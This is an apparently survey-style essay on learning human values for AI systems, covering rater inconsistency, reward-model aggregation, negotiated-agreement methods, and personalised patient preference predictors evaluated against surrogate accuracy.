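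Collecting more answers does not remove a bias that consistently favors one option. Suppose B's utility is 0.5 higher than A's, but the person adds 1 to whichever option comes first. If A always comes first, they choose it 62% of the time, and a researcher with a million such answers will be almost certain that the person prefers A. If the researcher shuffles the order, the person chooses A 62% of the time when it comes first and 18% when it comes second, or 40% overall, so the researcher correctly infers that the person prefers B. The effect of wording is harder to remove, because there may be no neutral way to word the question.

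In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot responses, they found 44 cases where a person rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real opinion and 14 to people forming an opinion on the spot.

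The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful requests to an AI system are. When two requests had the same meaning in different words, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Some of these pairs may not have seemed equivalent to the raters. For example, one of the reactor requests mentions ignoring alarms, while the other is about maximising power.

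The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the other half, and removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pulls results towards leniency. However, someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could produce part of the 13-point difference. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close majorities.

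Some suspected influences on people's answers turn out to be small. Critics of RLHF worry that people reward chatbots for agreeing with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined 9,432 English comparisons from the Community Alignment dataset. People chose the more agreeable response in 16.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 15.7%. In the rest, the responses were equally agreeable.

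### Separating values from errors

To correct a consistent tendency in a person's answers, a researcher must know that it is an error and not part of what the person values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot show which it is. They model a person as a reward function, which is what the person values, and a planner, which is everything that turns those values into behaviour, including biases and mistakes.

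For example, imagine someone who keeps the money every time they have a chance to give £10 to charity. At least four explanations fit.

| What the person values | How they choose | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the money more than giving it | Pick the better option | Keep it |
| Giving the money more than keeping it | Mean to give, but always put it off | Keep it |
| Giving the money more than keeping it | Pick the worse option | Keep it |
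| Neither | Follow a habit | Keep it |

All four explanations predict the same behaviour, so they would have the same accuracy on held-out choices. But the right action for an AI assistant depends on which explanation is true. If the person wants to donate but keeps putting it off, the assistant might set up an automatic donation, which would be wrong if the person prefers to keep the money.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that, for any behaviour and any set of values, there is a possible planner that ignores the values and produces that behaviour. Every set of values is therefore compatible with everything the person does. More data cannot help, because the proof already assumes that the researcher knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

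Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not identify the person's values. Any sensible account of a person can be reversed, so that the person has the opposite values and always tries to do badly by them. Describing the reversed account takes hardly any more information, so simplicity cannot rule it out. They also conjecture that a sensible account is more complex than some absurd ones, such as that people value doing exactly what they do, because it has to include details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This conjecture is less convincing than their proof about reversed accounts, because a sensible account could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate behaviour as complicated as a person's. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity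 still cannot rule out the reversed account.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that value learning needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what counts as reasonable that nobody can derive from observing behaviour. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone has made a mistake.

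Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a few such assumptions would be enough. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A researcher using a model that treats errors as random cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They then added either the assumption that the person's choices are close to the best ones or the assumption that the researcher already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

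Researchers tested whether a model could learn an agent's bias from data, using simulated agents that moved around a grid to collect rewards and had known biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Learning the bias sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network that learned it was only an approximate planner, and its inaccuracies outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

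Other results are more encouraging. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) found that, for several simulated biases, small errors in the model of a person's biases did not lead to large errors in the inferred values. A known bias can even make values easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person would avoid a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards they preferred, so their behaviour would not reveal their preference, while an overoptimistic person would take the risk and head for the reward they wanted more.

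Researchers can also intervene rather than only observe. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that a passive observer cannot distinguish a biased user of an AI system from an unbiased user in a suitably rescaled environment, and considers intervention as a further source of evidence. For moral questions, researchers might change the order, the wording or the time available and ask again.

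Such experiments can show what a person's answers depend on, but not whether they should depend on it, which is especially hard to judge in ethics. Almost everyone would agree that the order of two options shouldn't affect which patient gets a kidney. But when someone would divert a trolley yet refuse to push a man off a bridge, their sensitivity to physical force could be a bias or a moral conviction. Similarly, someone who prefers not to intervene may be hesitating or following the principle of doing no harm. A researcher who corrects for either of these last two influences is taking a side in a moral argument.

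### One reward model for many people

Combining answers from people who disagree creates another problem. Suppose 60% of people always prefer A to B and the other 40% always prefer B. A shared reward model has to score one option higher. If it scores A higher, it matches all of the majority's answers and none of the minority's, or 60% overall.

The model may not even reach 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a standard reward model ranks options by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The table adds an option C to the example and assumes people compare every pair equally often.

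| Option | Rank among 60% of people | Rank among 40% of people | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | Third | 60% |
| B | Second | First | 70% |
| C | Third | Second | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, so it wrongly predicts the answers of the 60% who prefer A to B. Raters who understood this could gain by lying. If that 60% pretended to like B least, B's share would fall to 40% and A would get the highest score.

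The Borda count also takes little account of how much an option matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing this information and 20% gain 10, the average user gains 1.2 units. But four out of five users prefer answers without the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover average utilities from comparisons alone when something that affects people's answers is missing from the data.

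*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, reports that in early experiments, models trained on conflicting preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues, such as the format of the text.

Some differences never appear in the data, because people can choose only from the responses they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between responses selected to express different values. After a bereavement, for instance, some people would want a chatbot to affirm their faith, while others would prefer a secular reply. The values in 21 language models' own English responses matched only 41% of people's preference scores. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of the responses in a model's set of four expressed traditional values or an emphasis on security. Asking a model to write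 four responses with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%.

A reward model can at least learn where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method gives each response a range of possible utilities instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in estimated utility in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two without labelling which was which. The drop showed that information was missing, but the method could not identify which standard a particular rater had used, so it would not help to predict one person's answer.

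### How often raters agree and how accurate reward models are

Raters often disagree, and mostly not because they are careless. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared the same responses. Excluding minor differences, raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset (Cohen's κ = 0.27) and 24% in the other (κ = 0.39). In samples of the disputed pairs, the most common reason was that people wanted different amounts of detail. Errors in a response, which some raters may have missed, contributed to 14% of the disputes in one dataset and 24% in the other.

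Standard reward models did not reflect this. They favoured one response about as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed.

Agreement is higher in some other datasets. *TaP* (2025) reports that human raters agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 comparisons, while language models agreed with each other on more than 90%. The models may share the same biases and mistakes, so their greater agreement does not show that they are better at judging what a person wants.

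People also change their answers when asked the same question again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between two chatbot responses to questions they had asked in the past, only one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

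The researchers then trained a reward model on the strong preferences and tested it on people whose answers it had not seen. It was right 72.8% of the time. A language model acting as a judge was right 59.6% of the time, about as often as always guessing the more common answer would be. By the formula for yes-or-no questions, a retest consistency of 74% implies a ceiling on accuracy between 74% and 85%, so the reward model could be almost as accurate as possible or still have 12 points to gain. The consistency estimate is rough because it comes from only 46 repeated comparisons and counts a change to "about the same" as an inconsistency.

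Accuracy varies widely between reward models and topics. In *DualEval* (2026), a public reward model picked the response that people preferred in 57% to 71% of pairs, depending on the topic, and a company's own model did so in 72% to 88%. Both did best on mathematics, where a response is often either right or wrong. These figures leave out ties, so they exclude many of the closest cases.

Reward models do worse where people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared one model's scores with human ratings of 500 items. The correlation was 0.25 for all items but 0.11 for the 65% with the most disagreement. Shared preferences, such as a dislike of errors, are easier to learn than personal ones.

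*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested personal preferences more directly. It used questions from real users and a list of what each user wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one response that met these criteria and one that avoided them. The best reward model, given no information about the user, chose the response that met the criteria at most 76% of the time. Some of this success may reflect the responses' general quality rather than personal fit, because human raters also found the responses that met the criteria somewhat more helpful and relevant. The users did not choose between the responses, so the test measures agreement with their stated criteria, not their choices.

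A better test of personalisation would compare each person's own model with other models on that person's held-out choices. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) proposes doing this with a reward model that has one part shared by all users and another specific to each user. Removing the personal part, or replacing it with another user's, shows how much accuracy comes from knowing the person. Most published accuracy figures for reward models do not include this comparison.

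### Four claims about modelling human values

Someone who says that an AI system "models human values" could mean at least four things, which require different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Effect of people's inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| It matches people's average answers | Average answers to new questions | Small if many people answer each question |
| It matches each person's answers | Each person's held-out answers, simple baselines and a retest | Sets a limit on accuracy |
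| It reasons as people do | Cases where different ways of reasoning lead to different answers | Makes the ways of reasoning harder to distinguish |
| It matches what people would endorse on reflection | Verdicts after people have had information, objections and time, with a later check that these verdicts last | Sets no limit on the claim, but makes it harder to test |

Evidence for one claim about a model is often weak evidence for another. GPT-3.5's correlation of 0.95 with average ratings supports only the claim that it predicts averages. A kidney-allocation model's 90% accuracy supports the claim that it predicts individuals' answers, but reveals little about how those people reason.

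The noise ceiling limits how well a model can predict a person's individual answers, because those answers include slips. It does not limit how well a model can predict what the person would endorse on reflection, because they would disown the slips. Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no moral questions and gives their usual answer 90% of the time. On 15 of the questions, the usual answer is a reaction to the wording that the person would reject on reflection. A model that always predicts the usual answer matches 90% of the person's answers but only 85% of their considered views. A model that always predicts the considered view matches 100% of those views but only 78% of the answers. The second model is the better choice for an AI system that is supposed to respect the person's considered views, but selecting by accuracy on held-out answers would favor the first.

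One problem with the claim about reflection is that people may not have a single considered view to discover. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and in which some people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. They also note that philosophers dispute the idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their principles and their judgments of particular cases until the two fit together. Ghafouri and colleagues go further, arguing that on many subjects people have no preference until someone asks. If equally fair ways of reflecting led the same person to different conclusions, a model could match one of them, but calling that conclusion the person's true view would require a further argument.

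Most of the changes in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest looked like noise, so coming later doesn't make an answer a considered view either. To test the claim about reflection, researchers would need to give people relevant facts and the best objections to their answers, vary the order, and check weeks later whether the new verdicts had lasted.

Developers often infer people's values from their answers without testing the steps in that inference. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind this approach: that preferences adequately represent values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that training AI systems on preference data is a sound way to make them safe. Predicting every person's choices perfectly would not show that any of these assumptions is true.

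### Estimating what people would agree to

Another response to inconsistent and conflicting answers is to have AI systems estimate what the people affected by a decision would agree to, instead of treating the answers themselves as the target. Levine and colleagues propose this as an application of resource-rational contractualism, their theory of human moral thinking. They argue that a reward model trained on everyone's answers can easily impose one group's values on the others, and that an agreement reached through a fair process prevents this.

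For new problems that affect many people, the AI system might bring real people together, for example in a citizens' assembly. Otherwise it would use the same shortcuts as people do, such as virtual bargaining for unusual cases and accepted rules for routine ones. Levine and colleagues suggest choosing the method m with the highest expected value of

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N − C(m)

Δuᵢ is how much person i gains compared with having no agreement, and C(m) is the effort of using the method. The first part, the product of the gains, comes from Nash's bargaining theory. Suppose a simple rule takes no effort and two people gain 2 each, for a product of 4. A simulated negotiation takes 3 units of effort and they gain 3 each, for a product of 9. Subtracting the effort leaves 6, which is more than 4, so the negotiation is worth the effort.

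Levine and colleagues present this as one possible formula. It has a technical weakness, which is that the choice of method can depend on the unit of utility. If the unit were twice as large, the gains would become 1 each for the rule and 1.5 each for the negotiation, and the cost would become 1.5. The rule would then score 1 and the negotiation 0.75, which would reverse the choice although nothing real had changed. A developer using the formula would therefore have to justify a particular unit.

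Some evidence suggests that people find the Nash product a fair way to compromise. In Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), *Intuitions of Compromise*, participants in the United States chose between three health policies that would affect three equally large groups. In one scenario, a policy would save two of the groups $101 per medical visit and the third group $1, while another would save every group $51. The first policy has the larger sum of savings (203 against 153), but the second has the larger Nash product, which is the savings multiplied together (132,651 against 10,201).

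When the product and the sum favoured different policies, participants usually chose the one favoured by the product. With charts to help them, they did so in 145 to 165 of 216 answers, depending on the type of chart, and chose the one favoured by the sum in 24 to 38. Without charts, the numbers were 116 and 37. Participants also preferred the product to rules that considered only the worst-off group or that subtracted a penalty for inequality from the sum.

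The result without charts is less reliable. In scenarios where the sum and the product favoured the same policy, participants without charts chose it in only 56 of 132 answers, not far above the 44 expected from guessing. They may have found the numbers hard to compare. The results are also for the group as a whole, so they do not show whether each person used the same principle consistently. The choice of method may seldom matter. When Moore and colleagues applied both methods to data from the Moral Machine, the methods gave different answers in only 0.7% of cases, but the figure was 15% for a dataset about conflicting moral values.

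The proposal also faces moral objections, some of which carry over from the theory of human judgment, such as the difficulty of accounting for animals and future generations. Bargaining can also reward people who are already powerful, because it measures gains from where each person would be without an agreement. If two people divide $100 and neither gets anything without a deal, maximizing the Nash product gives them $50 each. If one of them could get $40 without a deal, that person gets $70 and the other gets $30. Moore and colleagues cite a published argument that the Nash product is too conservative and that the sum is better.

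Estimating what people would agree to still requires inferring their values from inconsistent answers. Participants in the policy experiment knew exactly how much each group would gain, but an AI system would have to estimate this, probably from people's choices. The Nash product is especially sensitive to errors about people who gain very little. If one person's true gain is 1 and the system estimates it as 2, the product doubles, however many other people are involved. If the person would actually lose from the arrangement, they would have no reason to agree to it, but an AI system that relied on its own estimate might never detect this.

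## Building a moral model for one person

A model that acts for one person avoids the problem of combining many people's values, but its predictions still have to be accurate enough to be worth using. The accuracy required depends on who would decide without the model. If the person can answer for themselves, the model has to save enough effort to justify its mistakes. When other people would have to guess the person's answer, the model only has to be more accurate than their guesses.

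When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, a surrogate, usually a relative, tries to decide as the patient would have. The choice often depends on how the patient would weigh a longer life against suffering, dependence and the burden on their family.

### The patient preference predictor

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a 2014 proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler to survey many people about their circumstances, their values and the treatments they would want in imagined situations. A statistical model would then estimate an incapacitated patient's most likely preference from characteristics such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that respect for patients requires predictions based on their own values, not on what similar people want.

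Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded with a personalised version, the P4. Developers would fine-tune a language model on text by or about the patient, such as emails, health records, interviews and questionnaire answers. If the patient lost the capacity to decide, doctors or relatives would describe the medical situation and ask the model what the patient would want. The model could also point to evidence, such as an old email in which the patient wrote that they would never want to live if they couldn't communicate. The relatives and doctors would remain responsible for the decision.

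The P4 is meant to follow a patient's deeper values, even when the patient would choose otherwise. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, give the example of someone who would refuse an intravenous drug because of an extreme fear of needles. The P4 should still recommend the drug if it fits the patient's deeper values. This aim is sensible, but it is harder to test a model against people's considered views than against their ordinary answers.

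### How often relatives are right

Researchers test surrogates' predictions by asking people who can still make decisions what they would want in imagined scenarios, and asking their surrogates to predict the answers. They use imagined scenarios because an unconscious patient cannot confirm whether a relative guessed correctly. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 such studies in a 2006 meta-analysis. The studies included 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* More than 90% of the scenarios involved life-saving or life-sustaining treatment.

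Surrogates predicted 68% of the answers correctly (95% confidence interval, 63% to 72%). *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that they were right 79% of the time about the patient's current health but only 58% of the time about dementia, when patients are especially likely to need a surrogate. A newer review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71%, with the middle half of the results between 64% and 75%.

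Discussing a patient's wishes does not reliably help surrogates predict them. The meta-analysis found no improvement from one-time informal conversations, and *I Wish I Knew* cites a study of couples in which advance care planning did not predict how accurately people reported their partner's preferences. However, one study in the dementia review found that surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate.

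Even 68% may overstate how well relatives know what a particular patient wants, because many patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study of 200 pairs who considered four choices after an imagined stroke. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how often a rule that always predicted the patients' more common answer would be right.

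| Choice | Surrogates | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot removal or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |
| Adaptive clinical trial or the drug | 49% | 58% |

The surrogates did worse than the rule on every choice. The rule has an advantage because it uses the patients' own answers to find the more common one, but a large survey could provide nearly the same information. A predictor that beats relatives may therefore be using no information about the individual patient.

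### Tests of the predictors

Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues built the first predictor based on machine learning. For *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), they used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences. The highest accuracy was 70.6%. All three models, including the one that used only demographic data, were more accurate than the participants' partners.

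Researchers have also tested language models, though often on simulated patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues simulated 50 patients based on real cancer patients' answers. GPT-4 was given 28 of each simulated patient's treatment choices and predicted 20 others with 70.5% accuracy. In another experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

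In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (2026), the same team, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on 605 simulated patients who chose between donor kidneys. Its accuracy was 75.5% with one earlier choice from the patient and 80.0% with five. The researchers drew the patients' weights, so they could calculate exactly how accurate a perfect model would be. Comparing GPT-4 with that maximum would show how much of its 20% error rate with five choices was avoidable.

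A language model may not be the best tool for predicting a person's moral judgments when their earlier choices are available. *Who Gets the Kidney?* found that giving language models 20 of a person's kidney allocation decisions led to little or no systematic improvement in predicting that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was 82% accurate.

The most promising result with real people is less impressive than it first appears. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people in Singapore whether they would want resuscitation in five scenarios. Participants recorded their choice, then saw a recommendation from a system based on GPT-4o, which used their stated goals and trade-offs, along with their feedback from the previous round. They agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations (86.7%). The National University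 of Singapore's page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* cites this figure as an early result for the P4 the university is developing.

In nine of those 65 cases, however, the participant had first chosen the opposite and then accepted the system's reasoning. The recommendations matched only 56 of the 75 original choices, or 75%. Predicting the group's more common choice in each scenario would have matched 53, although that rule is based on the same answers it is used to predict. The participants who changed their minds may have had useful second thoughts, or the system may have persuaded them. An incapacitated patient could not reconsider, so a test of prediction should use the original choices.

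Earp and colleagues are optimistic partly because of Park and colleagues' interview-based simulations, and suggest that something like 85% accuracy would be much better than most human surrogates achieve. But 85% was the simulations' normalised accuracy. Their raw accuracy was about 69%, compared with a raw accuracy of 68% for surrogates. Comparing either figure with the surrogates' is inexact, because the survey questions often had more than two possible answers, which makes them harder to guess than a yes-or-no question about resuscitation.

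### Objections and replies

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a model is unnecessary when a patient's messages contain clear evidence of what they would want, because relatives and doctors could read the messages themselves. Without such evidence, the model has little basis for a personal prediction. A model might still combine hundreds of weak clues that no relative has time to read, but Park and colleagues' interviews about people's lives did little to improve predictions of moral and social attitudes. Asking patients directly about treatment would probably be more informative than searching their emails.

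Before they built their own predictor, Starke and Jox argued that a P4 would not understand a patient's reasons and might default to views common in the language model's original training data. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives can use an accurate prediction without knowing the reasons for it, and that developers can adjust how strongly fine-tuning affects the model. The first reply is reasonable for familiar situations, but reasons matter more when the cases change, as with the kidney models.

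Other critics would rather spend the money on advance directives, in which people record their wishes while they still can. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of promoting directives have had limited success, and that a P4 could draft a directive for the person to correct. Drafting directives may be the best use of the technology, because the person can catch the model's mistakes before anyone acts on them.

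Relatives might also find it hard to disagree with a computer. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported using a computer to predict what a patient would choose. They wanted surrogates to decide how to use the predictions, and worried that hospitals might use them to deny expensive care. The other five would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen.

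### How accurate is accurate enough

Earp and colleagues first argued that a P4 would need to be only somewhat more accurate than surrogates. Several critics wanted a much larger improvement to justify the costs and the risks to privacy. The accuracy needed depends partly on how people use the model. For a patient with no relatives, even 70% accuracy might be better than the alternative, but a model used to overrule a relative should be clearly more accurate than that relative.

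A model can be useful as a second opinion on a patient's wishes even if it is no more accurate than a relative. Suppose the relative and the model are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. They will agree 58% of the time, and when they agree they will be right 84% of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both are likely to make the same mistake about a patient with unusual wishes.

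A model needs to be more accurate if it will be used repeatedly. If its errors are independent, the probability that it gets n decisions right in a row is its accuracy raised to the power n.

| Accuracy | Expected errors in 20 decisions | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Errors are rarely independent, partly because some people are easier to predict than others. If a model is 98% accurate for half of its users and 82% for the rest, it averages 90%, but the chance that 20 predictions are all correct is 67% for the first group and 2% for the second. Errors about the same person can also share a cause. A model that has missed someone's refusal to live on a feeding tube will probably be wrong every time that question arises.

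Errors can also cluster on close calls, where the person might have answered either way. Suppose 16 of someone's 20 decisions are completely predictable and the other four are coin tosses. The best possible model would be right 90% of the time on average, but its chance of getting all 20 right would be 1 in 16, or 6%, compared with 12% if errors were independent. Most people would still prefer this model, because it never gets a clear decision wrong.

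The logistic choice rule gives a rough idea of how much each error matters. If one option's utility is 0.2 higher, the person chooses it 55% of the time, and a wrong prediction loses them 0.2 units of utility. If the difference is 4, they choose it 98% of the time, and a wrong prediction loses them 4 units, as much as 20 errors in the first case. Plain accuracy counts all errors equally. A developer could instead report how often a model is wrong about questions that people answer the same way every time. In Cheng and colleagues' cancer study, GPT-4's accuracy was higher when the treatments differed more clearly, which suggests that errors cluster on close choices.

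Wrong predictions on close calls can do harm, because the person may be torn rather than indifferent. A model that always predicts the more likely answer also turns a slight preference into a fixed rule. If a person would accept a kind of treatment 55% of the time, they would accept about 11 of 20 offers, but the model would predict that they accept all 20.

### Choosing which questions to ask

A model needs fewer answers from a person if each question is informative. In active elicitation, the system uses the answers so far to choose the next question. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested two methods. The simpler one asks about the pair of cases closest to an even choice under the current estimate of the person's weights. The other, a Bayesian method, considers many sets of weights that fit the answers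 and looks for a question on which they disagree:

information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no prediction in bits, from 0 for a certain answer to 1 for even odds. If two sets of weights are equally plausible, and on one question the first gives a 90% chance of a yes and the second gives 10%, the average is 50%, so H is 1. Each set's own prediction has an H of 0.47, and the difference, 0.53 bits, is how much information the answer is expected to give about which set is right. On a question where both sets give 50%, H is also 1, but the answer gives no information about which set is right.

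Zilberstein and colleagues proved that even with perfectly chosen questions, the number of comparisons needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of features. Their proof uses the fact that Q comparisons with three possible answers each (the first case, the second or neither) can distinguish at most 3^Q people. For example, if each of eight weights could take nine values, there would be 9⁸ = 3¹⁶ possible combinations, so a system would need at least 16 comparisons to tell them all apart, even if nobody made a mistake.

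Active elicitation also assumes that the person's preferences are stable, that the model has the right form and that the answers are not too noisy. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who violated each assumption and compared the two methods with asking random questions. When decisions involved five features and the simulated person changed the weights they gave them early on, the Bayesian method recovered quickly. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods were often no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because the earlier questions had been chosen to fit the old preferences. Both also lost most of their advantage when people followed if-then rules that the model could not represent. The Bayesian method worked well when people made random mistakes in their answers, but not when their weights varied from one question to the next.

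The best recent result with real answers concerns survey questions about values. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) summarised each person's answers to the World Values Survey as 32 numbers and used them to adjust a language model's predictions. It compared this summary with two earlier personalised reward models, LoRe and PAL. LoRe describes each person as a weighted mixture of shared scoring rules, while PAL places each person between several typical sets of preferences. Using a person's own VISTA summary instead of someone else's improved accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for PAL. These gains may overstate the benefit of personal information, because the wrong person's values can make predictions worse than having none.

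VISTA picks each question by how much the answer should help it predict the person's answers to the target questions, and stops when no remaining question should help enough. On average, it used about 8 of 131 questions and achieved 94% of the improvement that came from using all of a person's answers. That improvement seems to have been small. A standard adaptive questionnaire achieved 42% of it and trailed VISTA by only 1.65 percentage points, which implies that the full set of answers added about three points.

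Personalisation improved accuracy overall on PrimeX, a survey of opinions and beliefs about the world, but reduced it by 3.7 points where the person held the majority view. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether answers about general values can predict judgments of concrete dilemmas.

### When to ask again

If the person is available, the system can ask instead of predicting. A simple rule is to ask when

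(1 − p) × L > c

where p is the probability that the prediction is right, L is the cost of a wrong decision and c is the cost of interrupting the person. With p at 95% and c at 1, the system should ask if a mistake would cost 100, because the expected loss is 5, but not if it would cost 10. The rule assumes that p is accurate, so it fails when the model is confident for bad reasons, as it might be in a kind of case it has never seen.

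A prediction near 50% can mean that the model has too little information or that the person is undecided. More answers will fix only the first problem. Repeating an earlier question helps tell the two apart, since a person who gives different answers to the same question is probably undecided. Asking an undecided person is still worthwhile because it lets them make the choice, even if their answer is a poor guide to what they would choose next time.

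A person's old answers also need checking. Keswani and colleagues studied 404 people's kidney decisions and found that some participants came to rely on fewer features over time, while others seemed to vary at random. A system should ignore random variation, but reliance on fewer features could reflect either a clearer view or boredom with the task. Choices alone cannot show which, so the person would have to say whether they had changed their mind and why. For a P4, these checks have to happen while the patient still has capacity, perhaps after a new diagnosis or a relative's death.

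### Whether people want AI to assess their morals

*Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals* (Purcell and Bonnefon, 2022) examines attitudes to a related use of AI, observing people's behaviour to rate traits such as loyalty or sexism. In Study 1, 446 people in the United Kingdom said how acceptable this would be and how well AI would do it. For moral traits, 40% considered it unacceptable and 26% acceptable. Opposition was stronger for mental health (49% unacceptable, 23% acceptable) and weaker for other personality traits (34% unacceptable, 30% acceptable). People who expected the scores to be more accurate found the scoring more acceptable.

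Two further studies tested whether people overestimate how unusual their morals are. Purcell and Bonnefon divided 131,015 earlier questionnaire respondents into 16 profiles, according to whether they scored high or low on care, fairness, loyalty and authority. About 500 Americans in each study answered the same questions, saw a summary of their own profile and guessed which bar on an unlabelled chart showed how common it was. In the first study, 88% chose a bar that was too low, and paying for correct guesses in the second did not remove the bias. Random guessing would produce some of this bias, because most people belong to the more common profiles and most of the other bars are lower. But it would not explain why very few participants thought their profile was among the most common.

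The 506 participants in the last study tended to believe that AI would judge unusual moral profiles less accurately than typical ones. Those who believed this more strongly expected AI to do worse at scoring their own morals, though the relationship was weak. The general belief is reasonable, since both pooled and hierarchical models make their largest errors about unusual people. Participants may also be more distinctive than the 16 profiles suggest. Two people who both score high on care and low on authority can still disagree about many acts, and Ahn and colleagues found that most stable differences between people were specific to particular questions.

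In *People believe their moral traits are too distinct for AI to judge*, Setionago (2023) notes that participants considered moral scoring in the abstract, not in a particular setting such as a job application. Attitudes may depend heavily on whom the model serves. An employer could use a moral score against the person it describes, whereas a preference predictor is meant to help carry out that person's wishes. Earlier research found strong support for such predictors among patients.
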